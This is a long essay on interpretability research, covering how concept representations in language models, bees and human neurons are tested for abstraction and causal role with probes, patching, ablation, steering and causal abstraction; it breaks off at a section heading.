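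Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories about its preferred subject. The researchers could analyse 22 of these units while the patients retold the stories from memory. Sixteen still distinguished between the people or places, and none distinguished between the stories. A decoder using every recorded unit identified the person or place 84% of the time during learning and the story 46% of the time, when chance was 50% for both.

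The patients saw the same picture of a person in both stories, so the stable responses during learning are less impressive, but they saw no such picture while retelling the stories. The result is surprising because neurons in the hippocampus of rodents and monkeys tend to change their responses when the environment or task changes, and scans of the human hippocampus also show effects of context. The patients remembered which story was which, so something in their brains must have distinguished the stories. Rey and colleagues suggest that one group of neurons codes for the person and another for the place, and that a memory activates both together. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, by Rey, Gori and colleagues, proposes a similar division for appearance, with mostly invariant coding in the medial temporal lobe and sensory detail in the neocortex.

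The stories changed what happened around Jackie Chan, but not which of his characteristics mattered. A patient who had to think of him first as a martial artist and then as a singer might have shown more variation.

### Same and different in honeybees

Recognizing sameness is a more demanding test of abstraction than recognizing a famous face. A pair of identical colours has nothing in common with a pair of identical smells except that the items in each pair match. Giurfa (2021) notes in *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* that an animal that learns such a relation has to encode it independently of the objects' physical nature. Few people expected an insect to do this.

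In 2001, Martin Giurfa and his colleagues tested this on honeybees. Lee describes the set-up in *same difference*, a news report from the time. A bee entered a Y-shaped maze, met a sample stimulus, and then chose between two arms, one of which carried a stimulus identical to the sample. Some bees earned sugar solution by choosing the match, others by choosing the stimulus that differed. After learning the rule, the bees applied it to new stimuli, even ones involving a different sense.

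A memorised list of pairs could not produce this transfer, because the new stimuli were not on the list, but a simpler cue, recent exposure, might. Sensory neurons often respond less to something they have just responded to, so a bee could learn to approach whichever arm evoked the weaker response. This would work for both colours and smells. An experimenter could distinguish recent exposure from matching to the sample by letting the bee encounter both stimuli shortly beforehand and making only one of them the sample.

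The maze also tests behaviour, and identical behaviour could come from one shared state or several different ones. Shea notes that researchers who ask whether an animal has a concept often want to know whether its responses generalise across a category, or whether it can learn an abstract category such as same or different. The bees did both. It would take recordings from a bee's brain to find out which state is responsible, and whether it is the same for colours as for smells.

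### Copying a concept from one language into another

Researchers can test directly for a shared state in a language model using activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and see how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used this method on Meta's Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Each prompt gave five examples of word translation and then a new word to translate.

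In one experiment, the first prompt asked for a word such as "book" to go from German into Italian, and the second asked for a word such as "lemon" to go from French into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The output depended on the layer:

- When they patched any layer up to 11, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon".
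- Between about layers 12 and 16, it produced the Italian for "lemon".
- In later layers, it produced the Italian for "book".

So in the middle layers, the patch changed the language without changing the concept. The model seems to determine the answer's language before its concept, at least at the position where the answer starts.

This still leaves two possibilities. The model might have a single state for BOOK that it can express in any language. Or it might have a German BOOK and an Italian BOOK, with something like a separate dictionary for each pair of languages. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged activations across languages. If the activation for a concept $c$ in language $\ell$ is the sum of a concept part and a language part, $z_c + z_\ell$, then averaging over $k$ languages gives

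$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_c + z_{\ell_i}) = z_c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging leaves the concept part intact. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would mix five language-specific concepts, and translation should get worse.

The researchers averaged the activations for the same word across prompts with five different input languages, then substituted the average for the activations of the word that the French-to-Chinese prompt asked the model to translate. The model gave the Chinese word for the new concept, with a higher probability than when the activations came from a single language. Averaging over several prompts with one fixed pair of languages gave no such improvement, so the gain did not come just from having more examples. The researchers saw the same improvement in five other models.

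Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. This weakens the result a little, because the average included an activation for the word that the model had to produce. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they patched averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a definition in English, which was not one of the source languages. The model's definitions were about as good as those it wrote when given the word itself, or better.

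The averaging test can't distinguish one shared state from five slightly different states that lie close together, since averaging those would also work well. The concepts were also simple, such as "cloud" and "ant", with obvious translations everywhere. Dumas and colleagues point out that they did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

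*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) cites similar evidence from a more capable model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's internal steps and found language-independent reasoning with identifiable intermediate concepts.

### Prose, code and mathematics

Yuan and Su argue that invariance between natural languages, such as French and Chinese, is a fairly mild test. They wrote three problems for each of 18 reasoning concepts, including modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) and greatest common divisors. Each problem came in English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They gave the resulting 324 inputs to five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

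They trained a probe to identify the concept from activations for one form, and tested it on activations for another. Averaged over pairs of forms, accuracy ranged from 32.7% for GPT-2 XL, the smallest and oldest model, to 60.3% for Mistral 7B. Guessing would give 5.6%. But in the RSA, the correlation with the concept hypothesis peaked at between 0.10 and 0.20, depending on the model, while the correlation with form was much higher, between 0.43 and 0.53.

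These numbers are not directly comparable because their maximum possible values differ. Only about 5% of the pairs in this set share a concept, and with so few matches in the hypothesis matrix, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.39, even if every same-concept pair is closer together than every other pair. For form, where about 16% of pairs match, the limit is about 0.64. Mistral 7B reached about half of the maximum for concept and about four fifths for form, so form still dominates, but by less than in the raw figures.

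A concept can be readable even when the distances depend mostly on something else, as in the example with dogs and bridges. To isolate the concepts, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for each concept over all six forms and found the ten directions along which these averages differed most. When they used only those directions, the concept correlation rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to its limit, and the form correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.12.

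They had used the concept labels to choose the directions, so some of this improvement was inevitable. A fairer test derives the directions from nine concepts and applies them to the other nine. In that test, the concept correlation was around 0.3 for the three models in their detailed results, compared with a maximum of about 0.53 for nine concepts. The directions therefore generalize to new concepts, but work less well on them than on the concepts used to derive them.

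The probe was trained on problems in English and tested on the same problems in Python, so any numbers or names that appeared in both versions could also have helped it. The Python example for modus ponens defines a function called "modus_ponens", which states the answer. A stricter test would use different problems in the two forms and neutral function names. Without that test, the 60% result is stronger evidence that activations for matching problems share something than that they share a concept.

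Yuan and Su also patched activations between forms and measured how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. When they patched from English into mathematical notation, 65–73% stayed the same, compared with only 16–22% from English into code. They suggest that the important divide is between forms that state a piece of reasoning and forms that carry it out as a procedure. This may be right, but the measure depends on what usually comes next, and what follows a Python function is likely to differ from what follows a sentence, whether or not the model represents the same concept in both.

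Their narrower patches are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Swapping only the ten concept directions preserved 90–96% of the top tokens, which Yuan and Su take as evidence that these directions are compatible across forms. But swapping ten random directions preserved about 99%, so a high score can mean either that the patch carried over compatible content or that it did very little. Removing the concept directions did change the output, but removing the directions that track form changed it more in every model.

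### How much invariance is enough?

Humans would fail a test that allowed nothing to change with context, because their conceptions vary from one occasion to the next. In Shea's example, someone planning to hunt birds draws on different information from someone planning to keep them as pets. A language model's activation for "bird" could easily contain some of this information along with the concept, so we should expect part of the activation to change with context.

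*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* measured how much context changes a word's representation. For about 1,000 English words, it compared activations in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") with activations in prompts about the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. The difference between the two activations is the word's displacement. The paper reports that each word's displacement had its own direction and size. Concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

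A new context shifts all the words partly together and partly individually. By the paper's measure of spread, a typical displacement pointed between 38 and 50 degrees away from the average one, while unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees apart. A single fixed vector for a concept looks like a reasonable approximation that leaves out some meaningful variation.

The relations between words were more stable than their positions. Across 23 models from six families, words that were close together in one model tended to be close together in another. Words that moved in similar ways with context in one model also tended to do so in another, and this helped to predict, well above chance, how a word left out of the calculation would move in a different model. The paper concludes that concepts are stable because their relations to each other stay consistent, and flexible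 because context moves each of them differently. All the prompts were in English, so this is evidence about changes of context, not language.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, also found stable relations between concepts. They gave Llama 3 70B a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. Each prompt began with example descriptions and their answers, and the researchers varied which examples they used and how many. They used RSA to compare the model's similarity matrices across these contexts. The correlation with the matrix from 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24, and the model's accuracy rose with it, from about 80% to 89%. Part of this convergence may just reflect the model identifying the task from the examples. Once it had done so, the relations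 between concepts hardly depended on which examples were in the prompt.

Stable relations between activations are not enough to show that a particular state represents a concept. Suppose a change of context rotated every activation by the same angle. The distances between activations would stay the same, and RSA would show a perfect match, but a later layer that read danger along a fixed direction would get the wrong answer. A state counts as a representation of danger only if the part of the network that uses it can still read it when danger appears in a new form, either because the state stays in the same place or because the network can correct for the shift.

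It seems reasonable, then, to ask for invariance in whichever component the system uses, and only over a stated range of forms. A state that tracks danger across twenty languages but not in Python is fairly abstract, and it would be odd to deny that it represents danger because of that one failure. But the range matters a great deal in practice. Yuan and Su warn that a safety filter developed on English prose may carry over to mathematical notation and still miss the same harmful reasoning written as code.

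## Causal role in behaviour

A state could track danger reliably across topics, languages and formats, but if no later part of the network uses it, the network would give the same answers without it. This is why Harding, Yetman and the working criteria all require a representation to affect behaviour. Researchers test for such effects by changing a state and observing the output. However, "this state plays a causal role" can mean several things, and most experiments support some of them better than others.

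### What a causal role could mean

Someone who says that a state plays a causal role might be claiming any of the following:

- The state affects behaviour.
- The state affects behaviour that has to do with the concept.
- The state affects that behaviour because of the information it carries.

Yetman's example of a map of Toronto shows that a representation can affect behaviour without its content mattering. If the map's owner uses it to soak up spilled milk, it affects behaviour but not navigation. If the owner folds it up and uses it to prop up the phone that is giving directions, it does affect navigation, because without it the phone would fall over and the owner would get lost. But the streets printed on the map are irrelevant, since a blank sheet of paper would work just as well. The information on the map affects navigation only when the owner reads it.

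We can distinguish the reader from the owner with the phone by swapping the map for one with two street names exchanged. The reader would take a wrong turn that we could predict, while the owner with the phone would arrive as usual. Taking the map away can't distinguish them, since both get lost.

Yetman points out that information isn't a substance and causes nothing by itself. In a network, numbers cause other numbers. A state affects behaviour because of its information when behaviour depends on the state in a way that makes sense given its content. If a state encodes parts of speech, removing it should make the network worse at telling nouns from verbs. If removing it only makes the network worse at telling dogs from horses, the state does not function as a representation of parts of speech in that task.

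*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who study the internals of neural networks often make causal claims stronger than their evidence supports. One example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the activations are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the same change would work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

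### Ablation

Ablation means removing a state, or the information in it. To remove a direction $v$ of length one from an activation $h$, researchers compute

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The new activation has no component along $v$ and is otherwise the same. Zero may be an unusual value for that component, so many researchers instead set it to its average over a large set of inputs. They then compare the network's performance on a task before and after the change.

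If removing a component makes a network worse at a task, the component contributed something to that task on the inputs tested. A drop on one task doesn't show that the effect has anything to do with the concept, because the edit might have damaged the network in general. Researchers also need to test tasks that shouldn't depend on the concept. For example, removing a component thought to represent danger shouldn't affect arithmetic or verb endings.

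If performance does not get worse, the state may still have played a part. Yetman imagines a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at the same time. Either was enough to destroy the house, so it would still have burnt down without the grease fire. Networks contain a lot of this redundancy, partly because developers encourage it. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Later layers can also make up for a change in an earlier one.

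Researchers can look for redundancy by removing each candidate separately and then both together, always on the same input. Yetman compares this to having a time machine. Joshi and colleagues hold that claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for one edit and one prompt, since a researcher can make the edit and run the model again. It is much harder to know whether the result would hold for untested prompts.

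Neuroscientists have a similar problem with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the scalp briefly disturbs activity in the cortex underneath. Suppose stimulating one area makes people slower to name animals. The area probably contributes to the task, but the pulse disturbs many neurons at once, and the disturbance can spread to connected areas, so we can't tell from the result which neurons mattered or what their activity represented. Yetman notes that neuroscientists still argue about how to interpret these experiments. He takes this as a partial defence of the work on networks, because anyone who studies a complex system by intervening on it has to deal with redundant and overlapping causes.

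### Removing one piece of information and nothing else

One activation usually carries information about many properties, and an edit aimed at one of them can damage others. Harding gives the example of BERT filling in the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us." BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose a researcher suspects that BERT relies on information about which nouns are singular, removes that information, and finds that BERT no longer favours either verb. This result fits the researcher's suspicion, but it could also occur if the edit scrambled information about the sentence's structure, so that BERT could no longer match the verb to its noun. In that case, the experiment would not show whether BERT uses information about which nouns are singular.

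Harding therefore defines an ideal intervention, which she calls "ablate", with two conditions. Let $a$ be a function that takes an activation $h(s)$ and returns an edited one. Let $g_Z$ be a probe that reads property $Z$ from an activation and outputs a probability for each possible label. For every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for how the rest of the network reads $Z$, the edit must make the probe less certain:

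$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

And for every other property $Y$, the edit must leave the predictions of the plausible probes for $Y$ almost unchanged:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0$$

Here $H$ is entropy, as before, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The system uses the information about $Z$ on an input if an edit that meets both conditions makes its output worse. (Harding defines a companion intervention, "correct", to test whether a state is in error.)

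The definition refers to every plausible probe because nobody knows how the rest of the network uses the information. An edit might change one probe's output but leave the information in a form that later layers can still use. Researchers haven't settled which probes count as plausible, though Harding suggests they should have the same limits as the part of the network they stand in for. If that part is linear, for example, the probes should be linear too.

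An edit that met both conditions would show that the information about $Z$ mattered, and not just the state that carries it. But no edit can strictly meet the second condition, because removing information about danger, for example, also removes information about safety. Harding accepts that experiments can only approximate the ideal, so evidence for representation comes in degrees. She suggests choosing a finite list of properties that feature in rival explanations, keeping the edit as small as possible, and comparing its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. If no edit can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents.

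A popular technique called iterative null-space projection falls short of her standard. Researchers train a linear probe for a property, remove the directions it uses, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Non-linear probes can sometimes still read the property afterwards, so the technique may not remove all the information. It can also remove information about other properties. Suppose that part of speech and grammatical number lie along overlapping directions, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $(2, 1)$ has a strength of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ for number. Removing part of speech turns the activation into $(0, 1)$, which reduces its strength for number to 0.8.

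### Activation patching

Ablation removes a representation, while activation patching replaces it with a state copied from another input. After patching, researchers check whether the output changes as expected given the new content.

When copying activations from one input to another changes a network's answer as predicted, it is better evidence than a drop in performance. Almost any damage can make a network worse at a task, but random damage is very unlikely to produce the one answer that fits another input. When Dumas and colleagues copied middle-layer activations between translation prompts, Llama 2 produced the Italian for "lemon", which neither prompt had asked for. That is hard to explain unless the copied activations carried information about the language.

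Patching a whole activation also keeps it realistic, since the network produced it for some input. But the two inputs need to differ only in the property under test. Swapping "he" for "she" in a sentence about a doctor comes close. Most concepts don't allow such closely matched inputs. For example, a passage about a dangerous situation usually differs from one about a safe situation in many ways.

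Harding also points out that the patch copies the network's state from the other input, which the network may have misclassified. If it had mistaken a noun for a verb there, the experimenter would think the patch represented "noun" when it actually represented "verb". A correct output for the other input makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Steering

In steering, researchers add a vector to the activation:

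$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers push the network's activations in a direction, with a strength $\alpha$ that they choose, and look for a change in the output. A positive result means that pushing the network in this direction is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that the network normally produces it this way.

The best example in Yetman's review is Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the board nor the rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe could classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the network's activations. When they added a vector to the activations to switch a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. We would expect this if the network were using those activations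 as a record of the board. A general disturbance might have made the predictions worse, but it would have been very unlikely to make them legal on the altered board.

Yetman also discusses an experiment by Adly Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. They found a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and fixed it at ten times its original activation value. The model then mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have, and identified itself as the bridge. When they turned up a feature for brain science, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science.

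Yetman thinks these features appear to satisfy all four of his conditions. The effects certainly fit the supposed contents, but the evidence seems weaker than in the Othello case because the push is so strong. If a feature's strength never goes above 5 in ordinary text, setting it to 50 shows how later layers react to an activation they never normally receive. Harding warns that activations far from their usual values can cause strange behaviour, and that the problem gets worse with every layer the change passes through. The evidence would be more convincing if a push within the normal range had a smaller effect of the same kind, and if random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

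Steering can also fail even when a probe is accurate. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a linear probe was highly accurate, but pushing activations along the direction it found did not reliably change behaviour.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch only a subspace of an activation (one direction, or a few) to change one concept without affecting the others. This can also create an unnatural state, which is easy to miss because the output looks right. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can work by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

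A network with three internal units is enough to show how. Let $x$ be 1 if a passage describes danger and 0 if it doesn't. The units and the output are

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit tracks danger, but no other part of the network uses its activity. The second could affect the output, but its activation is always zero. Only the third unit affects the output.

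Now take a safe passage, with activation $(0,0,0)$, and patch in the activation from a dangerous one, $(1,0,1)$, but only along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ by $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the patch adds

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,v = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0\right)$$

The output changes from 0 to $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 = 1$, exactly as if the passage described danger. The patch uses information from a unit that has no effect on the output to switch on a unit that otherwise stays off. Patching either unit on its own would change nothing. A researcher could easily mistake the changed output for evidence that the network represents danger along $v$ and uses that representation to produce the output.

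In a reply the same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that this way of identifying illusions also rules out explanations that everyone would accept. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team had trained and tested its subspaces.

For a simple example of the problem, suppose that a network counts dangers, with $h_1 = 1$ if a passage mentions a fire, $h_2 = 1$ if it mentions a flood, and $y = h_1 + h_2$. Here $h_1$ represents fire, if anything does. Take one passage with only a fire, $(1,0)$, and another with only a flood, $(0,1)$. Copying $h_1$ from the flood passage to the fire passage gives $(0,0)$ and an output of 0, which is correct for a passage with neither. But we can also describe $h_1$ as a mixture of two other directions, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The output depends only on the first, and the two passages differ only along the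 second. Described this way, the valid patch looks just like the illusion.

In the network that counts dangers, the direction $(1,1)$ seems dormant only because of the passages we chose. It changes between a passage with a fire and one with nothing, whereas $h_2$ in the three-unit network is zero on every input. So it seems right to treat the illusion as a real risk of subspace patching and to check for it over many different pairs of inputs. Researchers can also test whether the parts of the network that transmit a patch's effect do anything on ordinary inputs.

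### Causal abstraction

The tests described so far each apply to one state at a time. Explanations of behaviour usually involve several steps, and a network can produce the outputs an explanation predicts through quite different steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes explanations that match a network's outputs from those that also match its internal states at each step. Causal abstraction is a way to test for the second kind of match.

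It needs a high-level model, which is a simple algorithm with a variable for each concept in the explanation, and an alignment map, which says which part of the network corresponds to each variable. If the explanation is right, changing a part of the network should have the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* writes this as

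$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is a change to the network. The function $\omega$ translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same answer as running the algorithm with the translated change.

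Take a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this has three steps:

1. Are these two shapes the same?
2. Are these two faces the same?
3. Do steps 1 and 2 have the same answer?

A simplified version of a network from the 2025 paper can do the task. Code a circle as 0 and a square as 1, and a frown as 0 and a smile as 1. The shapes are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the faces are $x_3$ and $x_4$. The internal units are

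$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

and the output is $y = |(h_1 + h_2) - (h_3 + h_4)|$, with 0 meaning "yes" and 1 meaning "no". The proposed map assigns step 1 to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, with the shapes counting as the same when the two units are equal. It assigns step 2 to $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way.

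To test the map, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the units for one variable from the source run into the base run, and do the same with the variable in the algorithm. Here is one such test for step 1:

| Run | Shapes | Faces | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_3, h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | circle, circle | smile, frown | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | no |
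| Source | circle, square | smile, smile | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | no |
| Base with $h_1, h_2$ from source | | | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm makes the same prediction. The answer is "yes" when the shapes are "different", taken from the source, and the faces are "different", taken from the base. Neither input gave that answer on its own, so the patch can't have just copied the source's answer.

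Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. For this map it is 100%. It would be about 66% over all possible pairs of inputs if we assigned step 1 to $h_1$ alone, and 50% if we left the network unchanged. The two units together carry all the information about whether the shapes match, and one alone carries some of it.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes how Atticus Geiger and colleagues looked for the three-step algorithm in a network that had learned this task. No set of units corresponded to the steps. They found parts that matched the steps after they rotated the space of activations, so that each new axis was a mixture of the original units. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by training it so that interchange interventions on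 the network produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

A trained map raises the same worry as a powerful probe, because the map itself might perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limits on the map, almost any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task. The algorithm's variables stand for concepts, so if every network implemented every algorithm, every network would have a state that plays the role of "the shapes are the same".

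The proof makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct. At every layer, each possible output must have some activation that would produce it. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for current networks, although the second or third fails in some settings.

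The result is plausible because, if an activation still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, calculate whatever the algorithm requires, and then find an activation that makes the network give the required output. The network itself only has to store the input and be able to produce that output.

Sutter and colleagues tested a small three-layer network on the task with two pairs. Accuracy for the step-by-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, as in earlier work, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so it no longer indicated where the network computes each step. The experiments also went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

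They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appeared. Only the larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. Because these maps work even on networks that have learned nothing, their success can't show much about what a network has learned.

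A map can still be hard to find even when the theorem guarantees that one exists. Sutter and colleagues tested another algorithm, which first copies one of the shapes and then calculates the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map they used, and they suspect that their non-linear maps weren't powerful enough.

### Which maps to allow

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Like linear probes, these stay close to what the next layer could read. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's own performance, while the most complex non-linear maps were nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this result appealing but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself on the task, which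 suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

Requiring representations to be linear could also rule out real ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, encoding each symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector. It reports that no pretrained large language model was known to store a variable from an algorithm non-linearly, but this could change.

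Researchers could also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, as some do with probes, so that a simple map with 95% accuracy might rank above a very complex one with 100%. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma, because researchers must either assume that networks encode information linearly or accept maps flexible enough to find anything.

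A third approach is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and found that its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. A real variable for the order of names should work for any names, so the perfect alignment seems to have depended on the particular names used in training.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also treats generalisation as most important, but draws a different conclusion from the theorem. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable map exists, however complicated the map is. A complicated map still lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts, but it may not provide a good explanation.

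One of the paper's examples shows what this concession involves. A circuit for the same task has two internal wires. The first carries whether the shapes match, but does not affect the output. The second carries the final answer, calculated directly from all four inputs. Neither wire carries whether the faces match, but we can work it out from both, since the faces match exactly when the wires agree. With a map that uses this fact, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. But to change the value of "the shapes match" without changing "the faces match", an experimenter has to flip both wires. The output then changes as the algorithm predicts because the experimenter has changed the answer on the second wire.

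It seems better to say that this circuit doesn't represent whether the shapes match in any way that explains its answers. The 2025 paper's account would also reject that explanation, while still allowing that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. The paper argues that we nearly always want explanations to apply to cases we haven't observed. A child who solves the task by comparing shapes, comparing faces and then comparing the results should also be able to solve it with arrows, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails with arrows, the state we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness of faces.

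For the same reason, an explanation that uses states the network itself relies on has some chance of predicting how further training will change its behaviour, while one that depends on an elaborate map has very little. The paper cites evidence from Jing Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to locate variables in language models. Those variables helped predict whether a model would get new variants of a task right, such as deciding whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

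## Abstract states and behaviour-driving states can differ

Researchers usually run separate experiments to test whether an internal state is abstract and whether it drives behaviour, and the state that does best on one test may not do best on the other. Opiełka and colleagues ran both tests on the same models and prompts. The attention heads that encoded concepts most consistently across formats were mostly not the heads that contributed most to the answers.

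### Two rankings of attention heads

The concepts were seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category ("apple" to "fruit"), cause and effect ("rain" to "wet"), translation, past tense and plural. Each prompt gave a few example pairs for one relation, then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete. The prompts came in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French, and multiple-choice in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in all. Opiełka and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two of Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

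They found the causal heads by activation patching. They took a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" and broke the pattern to get "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". Then they replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "dirty". They found the invariant heads by RSA, which gave a high score to heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same concept, whatever the format.

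The two top-five lists had no head in common in any of the four models, and the top-20 lists shared at most four. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so two random lists of five would almost never overlap either. Two random lists of 100 would share about two heads, and the real top-100 lists shared six. The two scores therefore seem weakly related, but the heads that score highest on one test are not the ones that score highest on the other.

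The researchers then added up the outputs of the top heads on each list:

$$v = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} a_{\ell j}$$

Here $A$ is the set of selected heads. If $A$ contains the causal heads, $v$ is a function vector, a term from earlier work by Eric Todd and colleagues. If $A$ contains the invariant heads, $v$ is a concept vector.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Function vectors for the same concept were almost at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so the letter answers in multiple-choice questions don't fully explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped by concept, although they kept some trace of the format.

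### The antonym of "salty"

To test what each vector does, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with two competing relations. One prompt gave three examples of antonyms, then two of translation from English into French, and then the word "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B continued with the translation, giving a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of "salé", and 2% to "sweet". They then added an antonym vector to the activation at the last token. The table gives the largest increases in probability, in percentage points.

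| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| English, multiple-choice | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The French function vector promoted what are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", so it encoded the language as well as the relation. The multiple-choice function vector mostly promoted an opening bracket, the first character of answers such as "(d)". The concept vector promoted "sweet" every time.

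The concept vector seems to strengthen the antonym relation, while the rest of the prompt determines the language of the answer. To test whether the vector stood for "English antonym" specifically, the researchers used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive).

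"Salty" is only one word, but the other results were broadly similar. Function vectors had larger effects when the format matched but often lost them when it didn't, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects. The researchers used antonym prompts to choose the strength of the push, so the antonym results may be the best case for both kinds of vector.

### How separate are the two?

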